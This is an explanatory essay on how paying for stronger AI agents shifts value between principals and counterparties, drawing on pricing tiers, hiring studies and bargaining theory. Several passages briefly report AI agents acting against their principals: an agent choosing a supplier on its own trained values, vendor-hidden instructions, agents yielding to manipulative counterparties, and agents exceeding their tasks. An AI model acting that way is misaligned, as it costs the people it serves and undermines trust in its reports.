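# When Paying for a Better AI Agent Takes Value from Someone Else

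## What does paying for a better AI agent buy, and whom can it affect?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal for someone with little supervision. It takes in information, plans, and carries out a task in several steps, usually with a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) choosing each step. For example, a chatbot might draft a letter to a landlord, while an agent could also send it, read the reply and answer it. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) describe agents ranging from those with one narrow job in a fixed workflow to general-purpose delegates that manage goals in several areas at once.

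The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, a term from the law governing estate agents, lawyers and others who act for someone else. Some of an agent's work affects only the principal. But companies also use agents to deal with other people. The examples in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) include a procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier and a founder's agent that handles offers to buy the company. The other side in a negotiation, lawsuit or sale is the counterparty. A third party is anyone other than the principal whom the agent's work affects, so counterparties are third parties too.

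Principals can choose how good an agent to pay for. The capability premium is the extra result they get from a stronger model, and the fee is what they pay for it. Whether other people bear part of the cost is already a practical question. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market among the company's employees, people whose agents ran on the stronger model got better deals.

### How vendors sell better agents

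AI companies charge developers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. The rate is higher for tokens a model writes, including its intermediate reasoning, than for tokens it reads. The table gives the rates for four Claude models in late November 2026, from Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic calculates the cost of a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000, including $0.08 for the hour of running time. The last column applies the same calculation to the other three models.

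| Model | Reading, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | One-hour session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1.08 |

Per token, Fable costs eighty times as much as Haiku. Over the session, it costs about twelve times as much, a difference of just under a dollar. The comparison is rough because two models rarely use the same number of tokens on the same job. Still, the premium on a single task can be tiny compared with the value of what the two sides are arguing over.

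OpenAI prices its models similarly. Its *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. A version of Astra configured for legal work costs the same as the general one.

Speed is sold separately. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a buyer who pays double gets the same model at up to 2.5 times the speed, with no change in quality. OpenAI's Ultrafast setting costs three times the standard rate, and six times from March 2027. Faster output could determine who answers an underpriced advertisement first, but it doesn't make an argument better.

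Most individuals encounter these differences through monthly plans, which determine both which models they can use and how much they can use them. Anthropic offers Sonnet and Haiku on its free plan and adds Opus on the Pro plan. Pro subscribers pay extra for any use of Fable, while Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists Max at $100 a month, with five times Pro's usage. OpenAI sells Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Each more expensive plan allows more use, and only the $500 plan includes Ultrafast, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

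Users can also pay for more agents. Sharp and colleagues call the disparities that unequal access to agents may produce "agentic inequality", and they treat the number of agents as a source of advantage separate from their quality. Several limited agents working in parallel can outperform one better agent, particularly if they differ in their models, instructions or tools. Near-identical copies add much less, since their outputs overlap.

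### Capability, effort and loyalty

"Better" can mean several things here, and the argument about harm to others depends on keeping them apart.

Capability is how well an agent can do a task when it tries. Effort is how much computing time and how many attempts it uses on the task. Vendors let users set the two independently. When an agent fails to fix a bug, Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) advises raising the effort if the agent skipped a file or never ran the tests, and picking a stronger model if it had all the relevant material, clearly tried, and still got the answer wrong. The guide compares Opus at low effort to five minutes with an expert, and Sonnet at high effort to an afternoon with a good generalist.

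Effort can make up for some missing capability but probably not all of it. Anthropic reports that in its own testing Fable finished jobs that Opus and Sonnet could not at any effort level, but it gives no figures and has an interest in promoting Fable, its most expensive product. If a more expensive agent wins a negotiation in an experiment after using ten times as many tokens, the win may be due mostly to the extra effort rather than the model.

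Loyalty is how far an agent puts its principal's interests ahead of everyone else's, including its vendor's. Suppose a firm asks its agent to choose a supplier. The agent picks one that has pledged to end animal cruelty, because the pledge fits the values the agent acquired in training, and the firm loses money. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses a similar case to illustrate a breach of loyalty, since the legal duty requires that all the benefits of an agent's actions go to the principal. Even an extremely capable agent could breach loyalty in this way.

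The vendor's interests can also affect what the agent does. A company that deploys an agent can give it hidden instructions that conflict with the user's, a possibility that *AI Agents and the Law* also raises. Anthropic's constitution for guiding Claude's behaviour counts a person who haggles through Claude as only one of its "principals", alongside Anthropic itself and the businesses that build products on its models.

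Researchers measure loyalty in different ways. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, counts an agent as loyal if it never commits its principal to terms worse than the principal's current limit. It gives separate scores for how much of the gain beyond that limit the agent wins and for diligence, which covers whether the agent pursues the available remedies when the other side stonewalls. Two agents can therefore be equally loyal by this standard and get very different prices. A stricter standard, which required a loyal agent to do the best it can for its principal, would distinguish less sharply between loyalty and effort.

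A weak agent can also look disloyal. A counterparty can flatter an agent, press it, or invent a deadline. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* describes a standing tension between loyalty to the absent principal and helpfulness to the person in the conversation. If an agent reveals the most its principal would pay, an observer may be unable to tell whether it was too accommodating or too easily fooled.

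### Transfers and losses

In a zero-sum contest, the sides divide a fixed total, so whatever one side gains the other loses. If two heirs are splitting a fixed inheritance and one heir's better agent moves the split from 50:50 to 60:40, that heir gains a tenth of the inheritance and the other loses the same amount. A gain to one party that is matched by a loss to another is called a transfer.

A positive-sum task is one in which better work raises the total value, so everyone involved can gain, but some may still lose. If a stronger agent makes its principal better off by 5 and someone else worse off by 2, the total still rises by 3.

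Most negotiations are mixed-motive: the parties can enlarge the total and must also divide it. A sale creates a surplus, which is the total gain from the deal:

surplus = buyer's highest acceptable price − seller's lowest acceptable price

The price the two sides agree on divides that surplus between them. Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other. If they fail to agree, the surplus is lost and both are worse off than they could have been.

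Contests can also produce net losses because the parties use up resources competing. If both heirs buy stronger agents and the agents cancel each other out, the split stays at 50:50, but each heir has lost a fee. Some of that loss is a transfer to the vendor, but the computing and hours used in the dispute are lost to everyone.

So assessing an upgrade takes two calculations. The first adds up the gains and losses of everyone it affects, and the second checks whether each person gained or lost. The total can rise even when some people lose, and a counterparty who gets a worse deal is complaining about their own loss.

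### One person, three tasks

Take Hannah, who pays for a stronger agent and uses it for three jobs in the same week.

Hannah begins with a small program she wrote to sort her household accounts. It has started putting some payments in the wrong month. A weaker agent patches the symptom and the error returns, but the stronger one finds the cause. Hannah now has working accounts, and nobody else is better or worse off.

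Next she plans a photography exhibition with her friend Omar. The stronger agent finds that the printer will be closed the week they meant to order the frames, so it rearranges the schedule. Both of them benefit, although only Hannah paid. The task is positive-sum as long as they want the same thing. It becomes mixed-motive when they have to decide who hangs the pictures and how to share the takings, and then it starts to matter that the agent is Hannah's.

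Then Hannah buys a used car from a private seller. She has a maximum price and the seller has a minimum, and neither knows the other's figure. A stronger agent may research similar sales better, infer more from the seller's messages and time its offers better. Any reduction it negotiates is money that Hannah keeps and the seller doesn't get. But both benefit from the sale, and an agent that pushes too hard may lose it. A better agent might also find terms that suit both sides, such as an earlier collection date in return for a lower price.

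Hannah used the same agent for all three jobs, and it served her interests just as faithfully each time. The jobs differed in whether someone else had a stake in the outcome and, if so, whether that person's interests aligned or conflicted with hers.

### The argument

From cases like Hannah's one can build a general argument about where the danger to other people lies:

1. On solitary and cooperative tasks, a stronger agent harms nobody else.
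2. In contests, the same strength takes value from the other side.
3. This happens even if every tier of agent is equally loyal to its principal.
4. So capability, not loyalty, is what should worry third parties.

The claim about solitary and cooperative work needs testing on tasks that only look solitary. An applicant can polish a job application alone, but its value depends on how it compares with the other applications. Economists call a good positional when its value to the holder depends on how much of it others have. To test the claim, it would help to know who gains and who loses when stronger agents do ordinary productive work, and how much of that work is positional.

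The evidence on contests comes from auctions, litigation, and experiments in which strong and weak models bargain with each other. A better agent's effect on the price needs to be separated from its effect on the chance of a deal, because a price shift in the principal's favour suggests a transfer, while a change in the number of deals means the total value has also changed, for better or worse.

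Equal loyalty across tiers is partly an assumption, made to isolate the effect of an agent's strength. Testing that effect requires changing only the model while holding the agents' instructions and effort fixed. Whether the tiers on sale are equally loyal is a separate factual question. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI announced plans to test advertising in the United States on its free tier and on Go, a cheap tier, while keeping its more expensive plans free of ads. Advertising means the vendor earns its money differently from users who pay less. That is a reason to check whether their agents are as loyal, though it does not prove that the answers favour advertisers.

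To support the conclusion that capability matters more than loyalty, one also has to vary loyalty while holding capability fixed, and measure the effect on the people on the other side. An agent that quietly favours its vendor, or gives way to any counterparty who presses it, might cost the seller of Hannah's car less than a faithful one would. The "should" in that conclusion is also a moral claim, which measurements alone cannot settle, because people accept some bargaining losses as fair and object to others. That part of the argument depends on what makes an advantage unfair, and on whether anyone could limit the transfer of value without making agents worse at work that harms nobody.

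## When does a better agent leave other people no worse off?

The claim that a stronger agent harms nobody on solitary and cooperative tasks can be tested by comparing how any third party fares in two cases. In the first, the principal uses the standard agent. In the second, the principal uses the stronger one and everything else stays the same.

harm to a third party = their outcome with the standard agent − their outcome with the stronger agent

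A negative figure means the other people benefited. The harm is measured against what would have happened with the standard agent. Suppose Hannah's standard agent would have bought the car for $8,000 and the stronger agent buys it for $7,600. The seller may be glad to have sold it at either price, but he has $400 less than he would have had, so the upgrade harmed him by $400.

The claim is false if even one third party ends up worse off. The test covers one person's upgrade at a time, and the results can be quite different when everyone upgrades.

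Hannah's household accounts pass easily, since nobody else has a stake in them. (Capable agents also harmed outsiders in 2026 by exceeding their tasks, but that has nothing to do with contests, and the comparisons here assume an agent that keeps to its job.)

A joint project is slightly harder to judge. Say the exhibition would bring in $1,000 with the standard agent's planning and $1,200 with the stronger agent's. If Hannah and Omar split the money evenly, Omar gets $600 instead of $500. But if the stronger agent also argues his share down to 40%, he gets $480, which is less than the $500 he would have had with the standard agent. He gains only if he keeps more than about 42% of the $1,200. Agreeing on the split before the agent starts work would protect him.

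### The baker and her rival

Suppose a baker uses a stronger agent to plan her production. It forecasts demand better, so she throws away less bread and rarely runs out before closing. She cuts the price of a loaf from $4.00 to $3.80, and some of her rival's customers move to her. The rival earns less than he would have if she had kept the standard agent, so her upgrade harmed him, even though few people would call planning a batch of bread a contest.

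Economists distinguish between two kinds of harm to others, and the classic reference is Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954). A technological externality directly changes what someone can produce or enjoy with the resources they have. A pecuniary externality works only through prices and changes what they earn or pay. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, an article on a libertarian advocacy site, contrasts pollution that falls on a winery's grapes with a new Burger King that cuts into McDonald's profits. The winemaker gets less wine from the same inputs, while McDonald's can produce as much as before.

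The baker's rival is in the same position as McDonald's. He still gets as many loaves from a sack of flour as before. The baker's agent would have affected him directly if it had scheduled deliveries so that vans blocked his door every morning.

Economists usually don't count price effects as inefficient, because the gains and losses cancel. Suppose the rival matches the new price and still sells 200 loaves a day. He loses $40 a day, and his customers save the same $40. More generally, if a price falls by Δp, buyers of x units gain xΔp and sellers of y units lose yΔp. When supply equals demand, x = y, so the gain equals the loss.

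Price changes also lead people to make and buy different quantities. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) explains why this adds almost nothing to the total as long as the change is small. Firms and households were already choosing the quantities that suited them best, so a small change in those quantities makes almost no difference to them. The flour and oven time that the baker no longer wastes are still a real gain.

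None of this helps the rival. The reasoning also assumes competitive markets, where no single seller can influence the price, and two bakeries in one town don't fit that well. Each probably charges more than an extra loaf costs to make, so it loses some profit with every customer who leaves. The change also isn't small if the rival has to close.

Greenwald and Stiglitz's main point is that the cancelling fails more often than economists had recognised. It fails when monopolies or taxes distort prices. It also fails when people lack information or can't insure against every risk, which Greenwald and Stiglitz say is true of "for practical purposes, all economies".

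The rival would have paid in advance for a policy that pays out if a competitor gets a better agent, but he can't buy one. Without it, the price cut takes money from someone who would have paid a lot to protect it and gives the same amount to customers who would have paid much less for it. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, had already drawn attention to missing markets for contingent claims, which are contracts that pay only if a particular event happens, as insurance does.

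According to Greenwald and Stiglitz, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off in such an economy, though they leave aside how a real government would arrive at it. So one can't dismiss the rival's loss just because it came through prices, although this doesn't show that the baker's upgrade was bad overall.

Missing information probably matters more than missing insurance for the work people give to AI agents. In one of Greenwald and Stiglitz's examples, firms hire from a pool of workers and know only their average quality. Each worker who joins the pool changes that average, and so changes what every firm can expect from a hire. Job applications can work similarly.

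### The last table and the cover letter

Hannah wants to eat out on Saturday, and her favourite restaurant has one table left. With the standard agent, she would have lost it to a stranger by a minute. The stronger agent books it in time, so the stranger has to go elsewhere. The restaurant earns the same either way. The total benefit to the two diners could go up or down, because the person who books first may not be the one who wants the table most. If the restaurant had two tables left, the stranger could have booked the other one and lost nothing.

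The economist Fred Hirsch thought that goods like this table limit what economic growth can deliver, because as people get richer, they want more things whose supply the economy can't keep increasing. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he called these positional goods but never defined them clearly. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his idea as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Masters, land for leisure and leadership jobs.

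A job is therefore positional in Hirsch's sense. A cover letter isn't, since anyone can write another one, but its value depends on the other letters. As Tyssedal points out, the two kinds of good often go together. When many people apply for three attractive jobs, the shortage makes rank matter, because the jobs go to the three applicants who rank highest on whatever employers use to choose.

Suppose four equally good applicants want one job, so each has a 25% chance. One of them pays for a stronger agent, and her better letter raises her chance to 40%. The employer will fill the job either way, so the other three drop to 20% each. Her extra 15 percentage points came from them, even though she never dealt with any of them.

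If all four upgrade, each is back at 25% and, like the two heirs, is worse off by the fee. Hirsch described a similar pattern in education, where more people pursue longer degrees for the same leadership jobs. He called such competition zero-sum, but thought it tends to waste effort and leave people worse off overall. Tyssedal adds that "zero-sum" is only roughly right when supply can grow a little.

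This example assumes that the letter contains no useful information about the applicant. If a better letter gives the employer accurate information, the employer may make a better choice. The total then rises, though the other applicants still lose. The effect of letters written with AI on the total therefore depends partly on whether they inform employers.

### What happened when good applications became cheap

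Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. Their sample runs from January 2021 to July 2024 and covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They split the sample at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the site gave workers on certain paid plans a tool that writes proposals with one click.

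The study builds on the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling. An action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others, because then mostly able people will do it. Tailoring a proposal to a job might be such an action. To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals on nine criteria. Five criteria, such as whether the worker had evidently read the details of the job, were about tailoring and counted double. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The final scale ran from 0 to 18.

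The measure of effort was the time between a worker's first click on the job and their application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Even this small effort was informative, since workers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

The table compares the two periods. In the last three rows, the later period includes only jobs posted after March 2024, when the market had had time to adjust.

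| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a much better proposal (one standard deviation) | $26 | $15 |
| Did better proposals predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

Proposals written with the site's own tool scored 11.9 on average, and the higher-scoring ones tended to have taken less time. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer see it in the writing. The share of jobs that employers filled hardly changed, and an application's chance of winning fell by more than half. The large increase in applications looks a lot like the wasted effort Hirsch described, though other things, such as the growing share of newcomers, may have contributed to it.

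To find out who lost, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals and had to rely on prices and visible characteristics such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for able workers who were also among the most expensive, because they could no longer use proposals to show that they were worth the money.

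Average wages fell by 5%. Workers' total surplus fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time on writing. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Overall surplus fell by 1%.

These hiring figures come from a simulation of a fairly extreme case, since employers still placed some value on better proposals in 2024. The model also estimates ability partly from the effort workers put into proposals, so the results depend on the theory that able workers try harder. The jobs were small and the proposals took only a minute or two, so a letter for a permanent job may carry different information.

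The study also doesn't compare workers who used strong and weak models. It looks at what happens when writing becomes easy for everyone, while the with-and-without test is about one person's upgrade. But it adds a kind of loss that the example of the four applicants doesn't show. A good programmer who writes every word herself can lose work because other people's letters have made employers stop trusting hers. Unlike the baker's rival, she loses a way to be recognised that employers would have found useful too.

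### Newer evidence on applications

Evidence on whether AI helps the individual applicant is mixed. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also used data from Freelancer.com. According to the summary of the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), AI tools for cover letters raise callback rates but weaken the link between the quality of an application and getting hired.

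In an experiment at Tilburg University, recruiters from companies including Philips and PwC judged cover letters that job seekers had written with or without ChatGPT. The letters written with ChatGPT scored higher on average but brought no more invitations to interview, according to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026). Less qualified applicants improved most, which made it harder to pick out the best candidates. The researchers estimate that growing use of AI could lower the quality of matches between workers and employers by about 1%.

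The results may differ because employers adapt. On Freelancer.com, they began giving tailored proposals less weight soon after ChatGPT came out, and even less once the site had its own AI tool. If that is typical, early users of these tools gain while other applicants lose, and later users pay mostly to avoid falling behind.

Helping applicants write can also benefit employers. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites a study by Wiles and colleagues in which writing aids that don't generate text increased hiring by making résumés clearer. It also cites Cowgill and colleagues, who found that AI can make employers' judgement better or worse, depending on how it changes the applications of people with different expertise.

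*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is independent of the candidate's quality. It may also be unrelated to the quality of the writing. An applicant could then gain by paying for a favoured model, even if it isn't the most capable one, without telling the employer anything new.

Some of the harm falls on people who don't use AI. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, counted an average of 244 applications per opening in 2025, up from 116 in 2022, according to Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026). The British arm of the energy company EDF closed its graduate scheme early after 12,000 people applied in three weeks. According to *AI use in CVs and interviews challenges recruiters’ efforts to assess candidates* (2026), its head of early careers thought AI was probably contributing.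 Anyone who had planned to apply later lost the chance, whether or not they used AI.

Greenhouse also surveyed 500 people in the UK and Ireland about hiring. TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* reports that 89% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. Nine in ten had changed their hiring process because of such applications, and nearly half of those had added another interview with a person. Greenhouse has an interest in the problem because it promotes AI interviews as the solution. But if the figures are roughly right, honest applicants now face extra interviews because of what others submitted.

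### Is it the task or the setting?

In each row of the next table, the agent does the same work in both settings. In the last column only, its principal takes something that someone else would have had.

| Task | Nobody else loses out | Someone else loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a program | It sorts household accounts | It spots underpriced cars before other buyers do |
| Planning a project with a partner | They exhibit in their own studio | They compete with another team for one grant |
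| Writing a cover letter | The employer takes everyone who qualifies | The employer has one vacancy |
| Booking a table | The restaurant is half empty | One table remains |
| Planning a bakery's output | It is the only bakery in the area | A rival sells bread nearby |

So "zero-sum" describes the setting in which people use the result, and you can tell little from the task alone. Even for the setting, the term is often too crude. The baker's upgrade probably raises total value even though her rival loses, and letters that take little effort to write can lower it.

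Galdin and Silbert make a related point about job applications. When jobs are easy to find, a worker can use AI to tell employers what kind of work she wants, which may lead to better matches. She has a reason to use it to look as impressive as possible when competition is fierce, though the agent's task is still to write a good application.

Even the improvements in the middle column can leave someone slightly worse off. A baker who wastes less flour also buys less of it, so the miller loses a little. Almost any useful improvement in a market economy has a similar effect. If step 1 of the argument means that no third party ever ends up with less, it is false for much ordinary productive work.

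A narrower claim is easier to defend. A stronger agent leaves other people no worse off, apart from ordinary price effects, when its principal isn't competing with them for something scarce and the partners in any joint work have already settled how to share the gains. Working alone isn't enough, because the principal may still be competing with others for something scarce.

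## How does a stronger negotiator change the price and the chance of a deal?

Suppose the seller of Hannah's used car will accept $8,000 or more, and she will pay $10,000 or less, so the surplus is $2,000. The price depends on Hannah's share of it:

price = 10,000 − Hannah's share × 2,000

With the standard agent, the buyer gets half the surplus and pays $9,000. If the stronger agent raises her share to 65%, she pays $8,700. The $300 she saves comes from the seller, and the total surplus stays the same.

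That calculation takes the share as given and assumes the sale goes through with either agent. A stronger agent could affect both.

### Where a share comes from

Economists long thought that the price within such a range depended on "bargaining ability", a notion that they left vague, according to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. The mathematician John Nash found a way to do without it. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that both sides are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled. He then listed conditions that their agreement should meet:

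- No other available agreement is better for both.
- If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Removing options they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

Nash also required that the units used to measure each side's satisfaction shouldn't matter. Only one agreement meets all these conditions, and it is the one that maximises the product of the two gains. For the car, that means choosing the price p that maximises

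(10,000 − p) × (p − 8,000)

The product of the two profits is 1,000,000 (1,000 × 1,000) at a price of $9,000 and 910,000 (700 × 1,300) at $8,700. When people can divide the gains using money, as here, Nash's solution gives both the same profit.

Nash's assumption of equal skill rules out the advantage Hannah is paying for. The economists Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten (1972) with a version that allows for unequal bargainers. If Hannah's bargaining weight is w, the price maximises

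(10,000 − p)^w × (p − 8,000)^(1 − w)

The result gives Hannah the fraction w of the surplus, so a weight of 0.65 produces the price of $8,700. The weight describes her advantage but doesn't explain its source. Someone who saw the car sell for $8,700 couldn't tell whether she had a better agent or the seller was in a hurry.

### Patience

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) derived the shares from the process of haggling. The two sides take turns making offers, and either can refuse the other's offer, but waiting makes the eventual deal worth less. Suppose Hannah values a gain one round from now at a fraction h of the same gain today, and the seller values it at a fraction s. A higher fraction means more patience.

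When Hannah makes an offer, she only has to leave the seller as much as he would get by refusing and making his own offer a round later. The same goes for him. If x is her share when she makes the offer, and y is his share when he does, then

1 − x = s × y

1 − y = h × x

Solving the two equations gives Hannah's share when she goes first:

x = (1 − s) / (1 − hs)

If both fractions are 0.9, the buyer gets 53%, slightly more than half because she made the first offer. If her fraction rises to 0.95, she gets 69%. Both sides can work out how the haggling would go, so the seller accepts the first offer and neither side waits.

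The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter, which suits software that can answer in seconds. The shares then depend only on how quickly delay eats into each side's gain:

Hannah's share = seller's rate / (Hannah's rate + seller's rate)

Binmore and colleagues write that "it always pays to be more patient". If the seller's gain loses value at a rate of 13% a month and the buyer's at 7%, the buyer gets 65% of the combined gain.

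Hannah can tell any agent to bargain as if she were in no hurry, though even a better agent can't make her need for a car less urgent. In an experiment where both sides knew the figures, Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that the patience written into agents' instructions affected the split more than anything else they varied. A private seller might not believe that Hannah can wait. If he does, a cheap agent with the same instruction could get the same result, so an advantage from patience needn't come from capability.

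Agents also make haggling cheaper. In another version of Rubinstein's model, each round costs each side a fixed amount. If Hannah goes first and her cost is even slightly lower than the seller's, she gets the entire surplus. This would happen if her agent cost pennies to run and the seller had to type replies in his lunch break. Real haggling is unlikely to be so lopsided, but the prediction depends heavily on the kind of cost that delay imposes.

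Patience counts for less if something else could end the talks, such as another buyer taking the car. In the analysis by Binmore and colleagues, each side's bargaining weight is proportional to

1 / (rate at which talks break down + own rate of impatience)

Suppose talks break down at a rate of 40% a month and leave both sides with nothing. With the same impatience as before, Hannah's share drops from 65% to 53%, and she pays $8,940.

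### Outside offers, information and persuasion

A stronger agent may also find another car that is just as good. If that car costs $9,200, buying it would gain Hannah $800, but at equal shares she expects to gain $1,000 from the first seller. Her threat to leave isn't credible, so the price stays at $9,000. If the other car costs $8,500, she can gain $1,500 by leaving, so the first seller has to match that price, and the seller's gain falls to $500. In this model, better searching reduces the seller's gain only if it finds Hannah a better deal than the one they would have made anyway.

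Economists who study wages often treat outside offers differently. They assume that each side gets at least what it could get elsewhere and that the two sides divide only the rest. Hannah would then get $800 because of the $9,200 car, plus half of the remaining $1,200, and the first seller's price would fall to $8,600. Binmore and colleagues prefer the earlier approach for face-to-face haggling, but they warn that small changes in the rules can matter a lot. For example, a buyer's threat that an offer is final may work if the buyer can hang up as soon as the seller refuses, without waiting for a counter-offer.

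All these calculations assume that each side knows the other's limit, but Hannah and the seller have to guess, which leaves room for persuasion. If her agent convinces him that she can't go above $9,000, he thinks there is only $1,000 to divide, and an equal split means a price of $8,500. If he convinces her that he won't go below $9,000, an equal split means $9,500. He is less likely to succeed if her agent has researched similar sales.

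An agent's capability probably matters most in negotiation. Almost any agent can wait or search listings, but it is harder to infer a stranger's price limit from a few messages or to hide one's own.

### Why good deals fall through

Bluffing can also lose the sale. If the seller holds out for too much and Hannah offers too little, both walk away from a deal that would have helped them.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions, no bargaining rules can ensure that every worthwhile deal goes through. The result applies when each side knows its own price limit but only the range in which the other's may lie, and the two ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. It also assumes that both sides take part voluntarily and that no outsider subsidises them.

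The proof replaces the haggling with a mediator. Each side privately reports its limit, and the mediator imposes the outcome that bargaining would have produced. People will report honestly only if exaggerating would not gain them more. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that if every worthwhile sale went through, the gains needed to keep everyone honest would add up to more than the surplus from those sales, so some of the sales have to be lost.

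They illustrate this with a simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied. The buyer and seller each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, the sale goes through at the midpoint; otherwise there is no sale. Suppose each side's limit could be anywhere from $5,000 to $15,000, with every figure equally likely. If Hannah and the seller both write down their true limits, the car sells for $9,000. But Hannah could do better by writing a lower figure, and the seller by writing a higher one. When each uses the best strategy against the other's, the seller writes $9,500 and Hannah writes about $9,167, so there is no sale and they lose the whole $2,000.

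With these strategies, a car sells only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range, or $2,500. Only 56% of the worthwhile deals go through, but they account for 84% of the possible gains because the deals that fail have the least to divide. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure would produce a larger total gain on average. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile deal to succeed would have to pay at least $1,667 per negotiation, which is as much as the deals would be worth on average.

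Now suppose both sides know that the limits lie between $7,000 and $11,000. A quarter of the range is then $1,000. The seller writes about $8,667 and Hannah writes about $9,333, so the better information saves the deal and the car sells for $9,000. The model requires both sides to know the narrower range, so an agent may help more by showing the seller comparable sales than by keeping its research to itself.

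Stronger agents don't necessarily close more deals, because more strategic skill can make a sale less likely. With the wider range, two expert strategists lose a sale that two honest amateurs would have made.

The theorem assumes that how much someone will pay for the car doesn't depend on how rich they are. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption and showed that every worthwhile trade can then go through, if people's preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information. According to research cited in the paper, the losses also fade as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, but that doesn't help in a one-off sale between two strangers.

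### When the seller gains from facing a stronger agent

Because a deal can fail, the seller should care about his average result over many such negotiations:

seller's expected gain = seller's share × chance of a deal × surplus

Suppose the stronger agent cuts his share from 50% to 35% but makes a deal more likely. The two versions in the table differ only in how often the standard agent closes the deal.

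| | Seller's share | Chance of a deal | Seller's expected gain | Hannah's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, usually closes | 50% | 0.7 | $700 | $700 |
| Stronger agent | 35% | 0.9 | $630 | $1,170 |
| Standard agent, closes less often | 50% | 0.6 | $600 | $600 |
| Stronger agent | 35% | 0.9 | $630 | $1,170 |

When the chance of a deal rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the extra deals are worth $200 to the seller at the old price. But he now gets $300 less from each deal, which costs him $270 on average because nine in ten go through. He ends up $70 worse off, even though the total gain rises by $400. If the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.9 instead, the extra deals are worth $300 to him, and he ends up $30 better off.

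In general, he gains from facing the stronger agent if

new chance / old chance > old share / new share

Here the right-hand side is 50/35, or about 1.43, so the chance of a deal has to rise by more than 43%. That is impossible if the chance was already 0.7 or higher, since it can't go above 1. So a stronger opponent can help people whose negotiations often fail, but is of little help to someone who could count on a sale anyway.

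Even this calculation may overstate what the seller gets. The formula assumes that every deal has a surplus of $2,000, but in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the deals that fail are the ones with the smallest surplus. If the deals that happen only with the stronger agent have a surplus of just $1,000, the seller in the version that starts at 0.6 gets $525 on average instead of $630. That is less than the $600 he got with the standard agent.

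A tougher agent could also lower the chance of a deal. If it gets Hannah 65% of the surplus but closes only 60% of deals instead of 70%, her expected gain rises from $700 to $780, while the seller's falls to $420. Their combined gain falls by $200. Hannah would still prefer this agent as long as it closes more than about 54% of deals, so an agent that serves her faithfully may reduce the combined gain.

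There is some limit to this. The economist Rasmusen, who models toughness as a choice that affects both the split and the risk of breakdown, points out that the side with the bigger share loses more when talks collapse, so it has less reason to be tough.

### Trading the price against the collection date

So far, Hannah and the seller have negotiated only the price. Suppose the seller is about to move abroad and would save $700 in storage if Hannah collected the car by Friday. Rearranging her week would cost her $200. If they agree to that deadline, his minimum falls to $7,300 and her maximum falls to $9,800, so the surplus grows from $2,000 to $2,500.

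If the buyer and seller split the gains equally, the price is $8,550 and each gains $1,250 instead of $1,000. The seller is better off even though the price is $450 lower. So when a negotiation covers several issues, a lower price doesn't by itself mean that the seller lost.

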